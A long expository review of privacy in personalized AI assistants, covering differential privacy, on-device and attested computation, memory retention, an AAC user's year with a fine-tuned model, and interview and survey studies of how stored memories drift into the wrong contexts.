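Suppose someone tried to cover Ana's own replies with the same guarantee. She asks about another medicine, and a useful reply mentions her high blood pressure. Say the assistant mentions it with probability 0.9 when her data are present and 0.01 when they are absent. Then

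$$\frac{0.9}{0.01} = 90 \le e^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln 90 \approx 4.5$$

A factor of 90 gives very little protection. Suppose a reader of the reply initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that the assistant held a record of Ana's condition. After seeing the condition mentioned, the reader should put the chance at about 91 percent. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, no reply could raise that estimate above about 11 percent.

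A strong guarantee that covered Ana's own reply would defeat personalization, because personalization means that her reply depends on her data. If $\varepsilon$ were 1 and the assistant still mentioned her high blood pressure 90 percent of the time, it would leave it out 10 percent of the time. Removing her data could raise that 10 percent by a factor of at most 2.7, to about 27 percent. The assistant would therefore have to bring up high blood pressure at least 73 percent of the time with a user it knew nothing about.

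Theorists met the same obstacle in a different setting. They were studying mediators, which take in private information from many players of a game and recommend an action to each. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) explains that ordinary differential privacy doesn't suit this problem, because the action a player takes has to depend heavily on that player's own information. The solution was joint differential privacy, which *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (2012) introduced. Applied to an assistant, let $t_A$ be Ana's data, $t'_A$ any alternative to it, and $t_{-A}$ everyone else's data. The procedure produces a reply for each user, and the subscript $-A$ outside the brackets means all the replies except Ana's:

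$$\Pr\big[\mathcal{M}(t_A;t_{-A})_{-A}\in S\big] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr\big[\mathcal{M}(t'_A;t_{-A})_{-A}\in S\big] + \delta$$

Other people's replies can reveal little about Ana even when her own replies use her data without restriction. *Coordination Complexity* (2015) includes a method for this, which computes a differentially private signal from everybody's data and then lets each person combine it with their own. An assistant could apply the method with a shared model trained under differential privacy and a private memory for each user. If the provider never trained on Ana's chats and kept accounts strictly separate, other users' replies wouldn't depend on her data, and $\varepsilon$ would be zero.

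The guarantee holds even if every other user conspires against Ana, as long as she doesn't make her own reply public. But sending the letter to her landlord discloses her reply, so the guarantee doesn't cover what he learns from the letter.

The guarantee serves the friend who emailed Ana about a divorce less well. If everything in Ana's inbox counts as her data, the assistant's replies to her may reveal whatever the friend wrote. If the email counts as the friend's data, those replies must barely depend on it, so the assistant can't help Ana answer the email.

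### Which questions the guarantees answer

The definitions are enough to show how far each safeguard answers the three questions that Ana's letter raised.

| Safeguard | Who can obtain the data? | Did Ana agree? | Does it belong in this message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption and access control | Not outsiders or people without permission; the provider can | No answer | No answer |
| On-device processing | Not the provider, if nothing leaves the phone | Matters less, because the provider holds nothing | No answer |
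| Protected cloud computation | Not rogue insiders; the provider as a whole might | Partly: attestation can hold the provider to limits it has stated | No answer |
| Federated learning and secure aggregation | The server gets only combined changes | No answer | No answer |
| Central or local differential privacy | People who see the results learn little about her | No answer | No answer |
| Joint differential privacy | Other users learn little about her | No answer | No answer, because her own reply is exempt |

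The last column follows from comparing two assistants that have the same encryption, the same audited TEE and the same privately trained model. Both read the note about Ana's blood pressure, but one puts it in the letter and the other leaves it out. Every safeguard in the table holds equally well for both, because they read the same data on the same hardware and reply to the same person. Better encryption or a smaller $\varepsilon$ in training wouldn't distinguish them. Differential privacy over the replies Ana receives would, but only by also suppressing the warning about the other medicine.

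Weinberg and colleagues' claim therefore holds for contextual misuse, at least with these tools, but is a little too strong on consent. Consent to a vague promise means little, and attestation can let a phone check part of the promise, such as whether data is deleted after each session. Ana would still have to know about the promise, and a phone can't check that she does.

A trusted execution environment can even make it easier to bring new information into an assistant. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Side Chat, a feature announced by Meta that will let a WhatsApp user consult Meta AI privately about an existing conversation. If the protection works, Meta won't see the other person's messages, but that person may not have agreed to let an AI read them.

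### Data that nobody keeps

The best case for technical safeguards is that they can limit what a company collects and keeps. If the assistant runs on Ana's phone, the company no longer receives her remark about cold medicine, which changes the recipient, one of the five parameters of contextual integrity. The remark becomes more like a note to herself. The company can't sell it, train on it, lose it in a breach or hand it over to a court. For many people, those are bigger dangers than an awkward letter.

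Short retention also addresses the problem with the letter. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) says that Incognito Chat conversations run where Meta can't see them and disappear by default. If Ana had asked about the medicine there, and the conversation had disappeared as promised, there would have been no record of it to put in the letter three weeks later. This technical protection prevents contextual misuse without anyone having to decide what landlords should know.

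Removing the note works because the assistant can no longer use it, not because the data were secure. An assistant that kept the note on her phone would write the same letter as one that kept it in the cloud. An assistant whose server deletes everything after each session could also write that letter if her phone stores her memories and sends them with each new request.

Products also differ in what they retain. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ*, a temporary chat creates no memories but can use existing ones if the user chooses the personalized version. If Ana asked about the medicine in a temporary chat and didn't save the chat, her blood pressure would stay out of later letters. But if a note about it already existed, a letter written in a personalized temporary chat could still draw on that note.

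If the assistant forgets the note, Ana also loses the useful warning about another medicine, and someone who relies on an AAC app that has learned his way of speaking would lose much more. Keeping the note and having the assistant judge when it is appropriate to use would avoid that loss, but this requires a different kind of technical measure from any of these. With short retention, Ana would have to choose a disappearing chat while asking about a cold, before the lift had broken and she had any letter to write.

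## One man's year with an AI trained on his own words

Ana's letter is invented, but *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) records what happened when its lead author, Tobias Weinberg, used a personalized model in his everyday conversations. Weinberg grew up in Argentina and lost his speech at fifteen. In person, he types in large letters on his phone and shows people the screen, so that his face can convey the tone that a synthetic voice would flatten. His study is an autoethnography, a method in which researchers document and analyze their own experience.

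### Seven months of logging

From November 2024 to May 2025, Weinberg held his face-to-face conversations through an app that resembled the iPhone's Notes app, which he had used before. The app stored only his side of each conversation. By the end, it held 19,764 messages in 247 threads. Most messages were short, with an average of 8.5 words, though one update for a lab meeting was 377 words long.

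In the first two weeks he noticed that he was censoring himself. Without deciding to, he avoided swearing, gossiping with the doorman about people in the building, and making some of his darker jokes. With close friends he sometimes held back a remark because, as he put it, "I don't want the LLM [large language model] to learn this from me." Once he went back to the Notes app to complain to a friend about a neighbor because he wanted no record of what he said.

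Notes also keeps what people type until they delete it, so he was probably avoiding this particular record, which his co-authors might analyze and a model would learn to imitate.

Other AAC users share his unease. *Aging Up AAC* (2024), a study of apps for autistic adults, reports that users don't want every conversation recorded for training. It recommends an obvious way to pause collection and to remove particular sentences. Weinberg improvised a pause by returning to Notes.

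Some evidence suggests that recording bothers people less than it bothered Weinberg. *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* (Manson and Robbins, 2017) cites earlier work in which people who wore a portable audio recorder found it fairly unobtrusive. But that device captures brief snippets, whereas Weinberg's app kept every message, and he knew that a model would later offer him sentences based on them. He and his co-authors leave open whether the self-censorship would fade with time.

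Self-censorship also distorts the data. *Who Is in the Room* (2026), which examines AI recording in children's emergency care, warns that if clinicians act differently when recorded, a model trained on the recordings would encode "performance rather than practice". It cites a count of 3.75 hand-hygiene events an hour when clinicians were watched and 1.48 when they were not. Weinberg's self-censorship can't be measured this way because there is no record of the jokes he held back.

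### Conversations that would not divide

The team also tried to record the setting of each remark. Weinberg first grouped conversations by place, but this failed at a bar where he played music, because in one evening there he might discuss chords, ask about the health of a friend's father, and argue about philosophy with someone else. Grouping by topic or by person was no easier, because a chat with one labmate would lead directly into a chat with the next.

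Labeling the intent of each message went worse. If he tagged a remark as sarcasm before showing it, he gave the joke away, and if he tagged it afterwards he missed the other person's reply. The team settled for dividing the log by day.

Weinberg was the only person present for every conversation, and even he couldn't mark where one setting ended and the next began without spoiling the conversation. This is a problem for anyone hoping to build contextual integrity into software. The bar example also shows that location is a poor substitute for setting. The app logged only Weinberg's words, but a question about the father's health still put a third party's information into the log.

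### Training on a filtered record

Before training, Weinberg removed messages he didn't want to disclose, and an automatic filter for offensive language removed 269, or 1.4 percent of the total. He did this partly for privacy, since the messages were going to OpenAI's servers. He also didn't trust a model to swear or make dark jokes at the right moment, and wanted to keep those for himself. Self-censorship had already left some of him out of the data. The filtering left out more, which made the model less like him but gave him more control over what it would say.

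The model had to learn to complete each message from every point after its first word, so a message of $N$ words became $N-1$ training examples. The last word was part of the expected answer in all of them. If a twenty-word message about his family ended with a name, the model had to produce that name in nineteen examples, all from a single message.

The team deliberately overfitted the model, fitting it very closely to his messages so that it would pick up his quirks. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini's final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.087 on the training data and 4.889 on the validation data.

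### Three months of suggestions

The finished app suggested continuations in the line he was typing, and he could accept all or part of a suggestion. Over three months he wrote 6,564 messages and accepted a suggestion 153 times, about once every 43 messages. He accepted the whole suggestion 114 times. Accepted suggestions added 7.5 words on average, though most often he took a single word, and once he took 55. If his messages were still about as long as in the first phase, the model supplied roughly 2 percent of his words.

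That small share included suggestions he valued a good deal. When he described his work to a Venezuelan he had just met, he typed "Mi research es" and the model continued "en human computer interaction". It supplied 11 of the message's 26 words, in his own mixture of Spanish and English. With old classmates it offered casual Argentine slang. When a labmate didn't know what a knish was, the model wrote more than half of his explanation, including "basically" and "stuff", two words he uses habitually. At an empanada shop it suggested *doradito* for the doneness of a pizza crust, exactly the word he would have chosen. The word wasn't in his training data, so GPT-4.1-mini must have learned it before fine-tuning, which presumably made it more likely to come up.

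The model was also good at explaining his research. On a visit to a large technology company's lab, he accepted nine complete suggestions totaling 74 words and felt that they made him "shine". AAC users typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute, so 74 words would take four to six minutes, long enough for a conversation to move on.

In other situations the suggestions were mostly a nuisance. While helping a friend debug code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two, which added five words in total. When he was late for a flight, he rejected all 130 suggestions he received in about two hours at the airport. He also noticed that once a topic came up, the model's suggestions kept steering him toward familiar phrases and subjects.

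In his 35 diary entries, he rated the suggestions' helpfulness at 3.61 out of 5 on average, and his control over how the app represented him at 3.94. Weinberg and colleagues conclude that the model sped up his communication. The suggestions he accepted probably saved time, but the team didn't measure the effort of reading the ones he didn't accept, so the net effect is unknown.

### Private details in the wrong company

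Once, when Weinberg began telling someone his family history, the model completed the story after a couple of words. The details were accurate, and he had mentioned them only once or twice in the training data. He found this both impressive and invasive.

The model also brought up his religious background when it was irrelevant, such as when he was introducing himself in an academic setting or chatting with a labmate about the weekend. He might have happily said the same things to a close friend. Filtering out religious topics would be a crude remedy, since it might also have blocked the explanation of a knish, which he welcomed and also gave to a labmate.

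He could reject any of these suggestions, but other people sometimes saw them before he did so. People often read his screen as he types because it speeds up the conversation. In bars they saw suggestions appear and vanish, and sometimes mistook them for what he was about to say. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

Ana can delete a sentence from her letter before the landlord sees it, but Weinberg's listeners read his drafts. A suggestion could therefore reveal something about him before he could refuse it, or attribute to him a remark he never chose to make. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), who also design AAC tools, worry about the same confusion in *It's Complicated*, because AI features may give listeners the false impression that the software controls the message. When someone speaks by typing, that impression casts doubt even on the sentences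 he wrote alone.

### Why the model knew, and what it couldn't know

The app sent the model only the unfinished message, with no earlier messages or information about the listener, so the rare family details must have been stored in the model's parameters during training.

Research on memorization makes this unsurprising. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on student essays, clinical cases and invented job applications, then measured how well the models could reproduce private details. Memorization grew when training continued past the point where performance on new text was best, and it was worse with small data sets. Stopping early helped least with rare details that can't be predicted from the surrounding text, and a family story told once fits that description. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) suggests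 instead that small, specialized data sets may lessen memorization, but it also finds that the risk remains.

The same design explains the bad timing. The model could only use the words Weinberg had typed so far to distinguish a close friend from a stranger at a conference. His diary therefore shows how a model performs with a great deal of information about its user and almost none about the occasion. It can't show whether information about the occasion would have helped.

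### Which safeguards would have changed the outcome

None of these episodes required a breach. Weinberg himself received his family history, and the people in the bar read a screen he was showing them. That fits the claim that technical protections don't resolve contextual misuse. But his cloud-hosted system used none of those protections, so each episode has to be considered separately.

A model on his phone would have solved the connection problems. He had to turn the suggestions off on a camping trip without a signal, and he once waited on the subway for the next station so that the model could finish explaining his research. He would also have depended less on a provider's decisions, because a model stored on his own device changes only when he replaces it. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* describes how an update by the speech company ElevenLabs altered the synthetic voice he had carefully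 refined for presentations, so that its accent sometimes shifted mid-sentence.

Local processing would have removed one of Weinberg's two reasons for filtering the messages, the upload to OpenAI. It might have eased his self-censorship a little, but he said he feared leaving a record and teaching the model, and a local system can also keep records and learn from them. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how Paulo Condado, who has cerebral palsy, fine-tuned a speech recognizer on recordings of himself, using hardware he controls. With the larger of two models, the word error rate fell from 30 to 12 percent, and no audio goes to an outside company. Yet Condado and Lobo propose saving his everyday use of the app to improve it, which would create much the same kind of log that led Weinberg to censor himself.

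The family history, the religious references and the suggestions on the screen would all have remained if the model had run on a phone, provided that the local model was as capable, because the same parameters produce the same suggestions wherever they run. Condado's app avoids most of this trouble because it speaks what he has just said and doesn't propose what to say next.

Differential privacy might have prevented the family episode. If the team had treated each message as the unit to protect, no single message could have changed the model much, but the model would have been more likely to learn habits that run through thousands of messages, such as mixing Spanish and English. However, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that differential privacy lost most of the gains from fine-tuning, and *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes it as unstable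 and prone to making models less useful.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a more selective method. They train two models, each on half of the data, and penalize the first wherever it gives a word much more probability than the second does. This suppresses details found in only one half while preserving patterns common to both. The method brought memorization close to that of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness, though they didn't try it on anyone's conversation.

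Neither method would do much about his religious background if he mentioned it often, because the model is supposed to learn frequent patterns like that. So the claim about safeguards looks too broad for the family history but about right for the religious references and the screen.

### One author, who was also the designer

Weinberg chose the model partly by voting on which one sounded most like him, helped design the app around his own habits, and then judged the result. He types on a full keyboard and can easily accept part of a suggestion, which someone who selects letters by eye gaze may find exhausting. The study included no period with a generic model for comparison, and he knew what it was about when he wrote the diary. The reported episodes show that intrusions happen but not how often. Weinberg and colleagues do not claim that the findings generalize to other AAC users.

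However, his double role strengthens the evidence on consent. Hardly any user will ever know as much about a personalized system as he did. He had typed every message in the training data, removed the ones he didn't want to share, and knew how the training worked, but he still couldn't foresee which details would come up or in front of whom. Someone who clicks through a notice knows much less. An outside observer would also probably have missed the self-censorship.

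### Three proposals

Weinberg and colleagues propose that future systems decide when to make suggestions, base them on the context, and let users adjust them. Their app already had some user control, but they did not test any of these proposals as a remedy.

Better timing is the easiest change to build because the app already logs rejections. A rule that paused suggestions after twenty rejections in a row would have spared him 110 of the 130 suggestions at the airport. It would not have stopped a well-timed sentence that revealed too much. The authors also want designers to consider who can see a suggestion, but they concede that hiding the screen sacrifices some of the speed that suggestions are meant to provide.

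Matching suggestions to the context addresses the religious references most directly but is the hardest to do. The authors imagine several models, each suited to a different group of people, with software labeling the conversations automatically. Frisch and colleagues similarly suggest separate modes for friends, job interviews and doctors, and acknowledge that AAC users haven't tried them. Weinberg couldn't divide his own conversations this way, so the software would need other clues. Frisch and colleagues mention listening to nearby conversation, using a camera and identifying the person being addressed. Each method would collect more information about third parties to protect the user's privacy, and Frisch and colleagues leave open whether anyone involved would want that. Dividing his messages among several models would also give each model less data, which could make memorization worse.

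The study itself gives the most support to user control, since Weinberg could accept one word at a time and rated his sense of control fairly high. But this control couldn't protect anything a bystander had already read, and more settings would mean more work for people who already find typing slow. Controlling what enters the system might take less effort. *What should AI forget* (2026) describes Fence, which applies rules to keep sensitive conversations out of an assistant's memory. The paper compares Fence with the usual approach of deleting memories afterwards in a study of 15 people. A similar rule might have let Weinberg complain about his neighbor without changing apps, if he had trusted it.

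## What users say in interviews

Weinberg helped build the system whose suggestions surprised him, but most people use assistants they didn't design and know much less about what those assistants store. Several research teams have interviewed these users. The study closest to Ana's problem is about disability, which people often have to mention to get useful help but may not want repeated elsewhere.

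Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States for *When Disability Disclosure Travels*. All of them used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at least twice a week, or had done so before cutting back. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One blind participant tells the assistant that they use a screen reader and asks it to leave out unnecessary asterisks. Another participant has told ChatGPT about their wheelchair but never named their condition, because it never seemed necessary.

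Participants named a diagnosis mainly when asking about medical matters or when they expected the model to work out the practical consequences. Models sometimes missed those consequences. One participant, who cannot stand because of spinal muscular atrophy, had told an assistant about the condition, and it still warned them not to stand up too quickly.

### Two recipients for one disclosure

An assistant talks like a patient helper, but a company receives and stores what users say. Taheri and colleagues found that participants judged a disclosure by different norms depending on whether they had the helper or the company in mind.

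Six participants thought mainly of the assistant and found it easier to talk about their disability with it than with people, because it needed the information to help them and they didn't expect it to judge them. One would rather tell an AI than a rideshare driver that they are blind, because drivers had canceled rides after finding out. All six knew that a company was involved, but none said this affected what they shared about their disability.

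Three others worried mainly about the company, including data breaches and how it might use their words. They told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. Another participant had written their disability into the assistant's standing instructions to avoid explaining it repeatedly. When the company behind one of their assistants quickly rejected them for an internship, they wondered whether it had looked at their history.

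One participant feared that ChatGPT itself would judge them, so they used it without an account to keep it from building up a picture of who they were. Its early answers had amounted to advice to toughen up.

The grouping is the researchers' interpretation. Two of the three participants who focused on the company were also among the lightest users, so experience may explain part of the difference. People can also hold both attitudes at once. For *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which simulate a friend or partner. Many trusted the companion but doubted the company that ran it. They discussed their health and families with it, partly because it had no connection to their social circle and couldn't gossip, but some withheld photographs or gave false names. Several worried more about the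 company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much.

System-level safeguards address concerns about the company receiving users' data. One of Taheri's participants, who was wary of companies, wanted data processed only on the device. Another was happy for ChatGPT to remember everything as long as nobody else could open the account. Better security would meet much of what these two asked for, but it would not help the participant who feared being judged, because that harm comes from the AI's reply.

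### Relief and drift

Seven of the 12 participants welcomed memory because it meant they didn't have to explain themselves again. One complained that their smart speaker could never remember that they were blind. Taheri and colleagues argue that memory is an accessibility feature for people who type slowly, so weakening it to protect privacy disadvantages them.

But stored information also turned up where participants hadn't meant it to go, which Taheri and colleagues call drift. It took three forms:

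- **Over-anchoring** is applying a stored fact indiscriminately. A participant with muscular dystrophy, whom the study calls P2, had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, it now adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there.
- **Misattribution** is assigning someone else's information to the user. P11 does research for clients, and an assistant began treating a client's details as P11's own. It recorded P11 as working for organizations where they had never worked.
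- **Bleed** is carrying information across a boundary the user had deliberately set. P2 keeps a separate nutrition persona in Gemini. When P2 asked Gemini, outside that persona, about going to dinner with a friend, it answered that the place didn't fit P2's diet.

These examples mostly caused annoyance. P2 scrolls past the line about the bottle cap. Taheri, who conducted the interviews and is disabled herself, had an experience closer to Ana's when an assistant put a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails. She sometimes mentioned such experiences when participants didn't understand a question, which may have prompted them to tell similar stories.

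As with Weinberg's suggestions, this drift didn't require a breach, and running the same model with the same memories on P2's phone wouldn't have prevented it. The interviews therefore support the claim that system-level safeguards don't solve contextual misuse, although nobody in the study compared assistants with and without those safeguards.

Accurate information can also come up at the wrong moment. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. One user had been in a low mood, and two days later the companion asked if they were okay while they were happily singing karaoke. Another said they wanted something iced and got a reminder to avoid cold drinks. Contextual integrity fits these cases awkwardly because the user's mood or wishes had changed that day, while the sender, the recipient and the type of information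 may all have stayed the same.

Assistants also failed to use what people had told them. Five of Taheri's participants said an assistant had ignored a physical limitation they had stated. P2 had told an assistant about their muscular dystrophy, but when they said they felt unwell, it suggested getting up for a walk. Storing less would reduce drift, but it would not fix this failure and might make it more common.

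### The work of keeping contexts apart

P2 uses one assistant for business and another for personal life, with separate instances for different clients. They would rather correct an assistant that knows too little than one that has mixed things up. Weinberg's team struggled to sort his conversations into settings afterwards. P2 avoids that problem by choosing the setting first, which is easier when sitting down to do a particular task than when chatting in a bar.

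One participant, P11, lets memory accumulate but periodically asks each assistant what it has stored, finds about 90 percent of it right, and corrects the rest. Another participant inspects stored memories through the browser's developer tools, because reaching them through the ordinary settings takes several clicks.

This takes time and expertise. P2 had worked in software for 15 years and still decided that teaching the assistant when the advice about caregivers applied wasn't worth the effort. Products could do more to separate contexts for users. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory in software development, found that participants preferred memory confined to a project over memory of personal details that carried over into unrelated conversations.

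### Relevance and provenance

Taheri and colleagues identify two tests that participants used to judge a remembered detail. P2 and P4 asked whether it was relevant to the current task. P4 also wanted to know its provenance, meaning which earlier remark the assistant was drawing on and why it was bringing that up now.

Relevance alone wouldn't settle whether Ana's blood pressure belongs in the letter, because it does bear on how urgently the lift needs repair. A provenance note saying that the detail came from her question about cold medicine could help her more, because it would give her a good reason to consider whether her landlord should know. The note would be little use if an AI agent sent the letter before she read it.

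P4 might not want an assistant to remember questions about intimate health at all, even if they passed the relevance test. Such wishes vary enough that *What should AI forget* offers a taxonomy of them.

Only P4 asked for a provenance signal, so Taheri and colleagues present it as a proposal to test. However, five participants discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer comes from, and all five liked the idea. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, and one complained that ChatGPT showed when it had updated a memory but not which memory it had used. ChatGPT now lists sources beneath a reply, which partly addresses this complaint.

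### Why four people declined a control on each message

Taheri also proposed a control on each message that would let the user decide whether the assistant should remember it. Eight participants discussed the idea, and four declined it for different reasons:

- P2 couldn't say in advance when a fact would be relevant.
- P7 didn't notice when the assistant saved things, so didn't expect to use the control. That is understandable if, as Dash and colleagues found, the system creates most entries without a request.
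- P8 was content with memory as it was.
- P9 didn't want the assistant to remember them at all.

Taheri and colleagues conclude that per-message controls fail because whether a use is appropriate depends on the later conversation, as it did for Ana. This argument is stronger than the evidence that users dislike the controls. Only P2 objected for that reason, and P9 objected to memory itself. Of the other four, one found such options helpful, two took up variations on the idea, and one suggested that the model might just need better training.

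### How people think memory works

Users who misunderstand an AI's memory can't make good use of its controls. Zhang and colleagues found that their 18 participants thought about memory in four different ways. The "RAG" in the paper's title stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up stored text and adds it to the model's prompt.

Some participants thought memory lasted only within a single conversation. This is true of chatbots without lasting memory, which some of them may have had in mind, but someone who believes it of ChatGPT with memory on may share more than they otherwise would. Others thought the system trained the model on their chats and worried their information would become a permanent part of it. A third group thought the system summarized conversations and picked out points to keep, which is fairly close to how saved entries work. The rest said they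 didn't know, and even an AI researcher in the study had never used the feature.

The misunderstandings lead to different mistakes. Someone who thinks closing the window erases everything will see no need to check what the system has saved, while someone who thinks every remark goes into the model may see no point in deleting an entry. One participant understood that they could delete a memory but doubted that the company would remove it from its database, and the app's controls cannot resolve that doubt.

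Participants wanted to decide what the system saved, organize it like a book with a table of contents, and set entries to expire. They also wanted to choose which memories a particular conversation could use. One participant compared having a system infer things about them to "running naked". Participants wanted to know what the system had inferred and how confident it was, and to be able to delete the inferences.

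### Judging inferences from their own chats

People can't easily say how they feel about inferences they have never seen. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, therefore built a tool that drew inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories. It analyzed up to 100 recent conversations, extracted facts the user had stated, then had a stronger model draw conclusions from them. For example, the model might estimate someone's salary from their statement that they work as a software engineer at Google.

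Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States each chose six inferences that stood out to them, one from each of six categories. The tool then added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. One participant had 11 inferences to rate instead of 12, so the group rated 215 in all. For each inference, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they were comfortable with each of three uses. Of the six categories, participants were most restrictive about relationships and most permissive about interests.

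| Use of the inference | Mean for all inferences | Mean for relationships | Mean for interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves future conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers show relevant ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Third-party tools personalize actions for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

One example of the third use was a tool that considers the inference when drafting an email. This resembles Ana's case, except that her own assistant wrote the letter. Participants tended to see the platform as a company they had chosen to deal with, and third parties as outside that arrangement. When participants thought an inference was useful for the system to have, they were more comfortable with the platform using it, but not detectably more comfortable with advertisers using it.

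This seems to conflict with the survey experiment by Tran and colleagues, in which the recipient had no detectable effect. But each question in Monteiro's study paired one recipient with one purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers having the information or to advertising itself.

Participants were mostly curious about what the tool showed them. On average, they rated their comfort with the system having made an inference at about 4 out of 5, even though the selection favored sensitive inferences. Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

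People's comfort seemed to depend on how surprising an inference was, as well as on its content. The 23 inferences that people rated as both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. This difference is more informative than the link between intrusiveness and discomfort, which are almost the same measure. It suggests that telling people what a system can infer might reduce their discomfort, though the study didn't test this.

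Participants considered 166 inferences accurate but rated 23 of them as not worth the system knowing. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Other inferences were wrong because the tool misinterpreted why text was in the chat. It treated a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant, and took brainstorming for a course as evidence of an interest in acting. P11's assistant made a similar mistake with the client's details.

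The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they show what a model could conclude rather than what ChatGPT had concluded. All participants had also agreed to upload their chat history. People alarmed by that idea probably didn't volunteer, and they might have given much lower ratings.

### When control becomes a burden

Many people in these studies wanted to see what an assistant had stored and to correct or delete it, but they differed over when they should have to make decisions. Several of Zhang's participants wanted to approve entries as the system created them, while four of the eight in Taheri's study declined a similar control. This may be partly because the studies asked different questions. Zhang and colleagues asked about an ideal memory system, so participants could wish for more control without considering the effort of using it. Taheri's participants had to imagine using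 a particular control on every message. One of Zhang's participants had turned memory on and never opened the page for managing it.

In Guo's study, one participant wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and others wanted a list they could edit. Nobody argued against being asked, but Guo and colleagues point out that the question itself can be an unwelcome reminder. Monteiro's participants wanted to approve each action a third-party tool took based on an inference, though the researchers warn that approving every action could become too much work.

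These answers suggest that people would tolerate an interruption more readily when information is about to leave the conversation than when the system is only saving it. Asking Ana before putting her blood pressure in a letter would be an interruption of the first kind. None of the studies compared the two directly.

People may also act differently from what they request. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students complete tasks in a simulated ChatGPT without telling them that the study was about privacy. In the first session, none opened the settings for memory or model training, and eight showed no sign of thinking about sensitive information. In the second, a panel highlighted the settings, and five students used at least one, but only two turned memory off. The personal details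 were invented, so the students had less reason to protect them. Unlike ChatGPT's long-term memory, the simulated memory held only the last seven messages, so turning it off made the current task harder.

Samples this small can reveal kinds of experience but not how common they are. A few people can also account for much of a finding. For example, P2 alone supplied the leading examples of over-anchoring, bleed and separate accounts, as well as the main argument against per-message controls. Taheri's participants were experienced with technology, and Zhang's were mostly young and highly educated. Interviews also miss invisible personalization, because people can describe only the drift they noticed. All of these studies drew their evidence from users, not from the friends, relatives and clients whose information entered the conversations.

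## What surveys find about norms, worry and behaviour

Surveys reach far more people than interviews do, and researchers can build experiments into them by giving people slightly different questions.

### Judging imagined disclosures

Tran and colleagues asked participants to judge vignettes, which are short descriptions of imagined situations. In every vignette, someone had received the participant's ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers filled in seven details at random. Two of these were the recipient and the type of conversation, both parameters of contextual integrity. Three were transmission principles: whether anyone had asked or told the participant about the collection, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying details. The other two were the recipient's purpose and location. One participant might read that an insurance company in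 the European Union had received their health conversations to train AI models, and that nobody had told them.

Each of the 300 participants judged 30 vignettes on two scales from 0 to 100, one for how appropriate the use was and one for how much it would concern them. Because the details varied independently, the researchers could compare vignettes with and without anonymization, and the other differences roughly canceled out. They found these effects:

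| Change in the vignette | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Not informed, instead of asked for consent | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| Informed, instead of asked for consent | −0.37 (not significant) | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Not anonymized, instead of anonymized | −1.36 | +1.12 (not significant) |
| Identifying details left in, instead of removed | −2.03 | +2.33 |

In this experiment, safeguards have a small effect on how appropriate people find the sharing of chats. Losing all three protections lowers the appropriateness rating by about 7.5 points out of 100. Even with all three in place, when an American hospital receives all of someone's chats to improve users' experience with AI, the predicted rating is 41, below the neutral point of 50.

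Participants reacted almost identically to being informed and to being asked for consent. The vignettes also didn't specify whether the person asked had agreed. The result is therefore better evidence that people dislike secret collection than that they insist on giving permission.

The recipient, purpose, type of conversation and location had no detectable effect, but the experiment measured some of these less precisely than anonymization. For example, the 9,000 judgments were divided among seven kinds of recipient but only two anonymization options. Participants rated sharing with a big technology company 1.28 points more appropriate than sharing with a hospital, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. That difference is nearly as large as the one for anonymization. This imprecision may partly explain why the recipient seemed to matter much more in Monteiro's study.

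All the vignettes were about passing chats to someone else. None described an assistant reusing an old remark in a new task, as in Ana's letter. Anonymization would not help there because the letter has to carry her name.

### Sensitive chats and what people put in them

In the same survey, 82 percent of participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts, less sensitive than texts or phone calls, and about as sensitive as browsing history. Yet 47 percent said they discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35 percent personal finances, 27 percent mental health and 13 percent legal questions. The 82 percent and the 47 percent add up to 129 percent, so at least 29 percent of participants both rated chats as sensitive and discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT.

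The two answers are compatible, although Tran and colleagues call this a stark disconnect. Someone can want to tell an assistant about a symptom and also want the information to go no further. People may consider chats sensitive because they discuss their health in them, just as most patients would call a conversation with a doctor sensitive.

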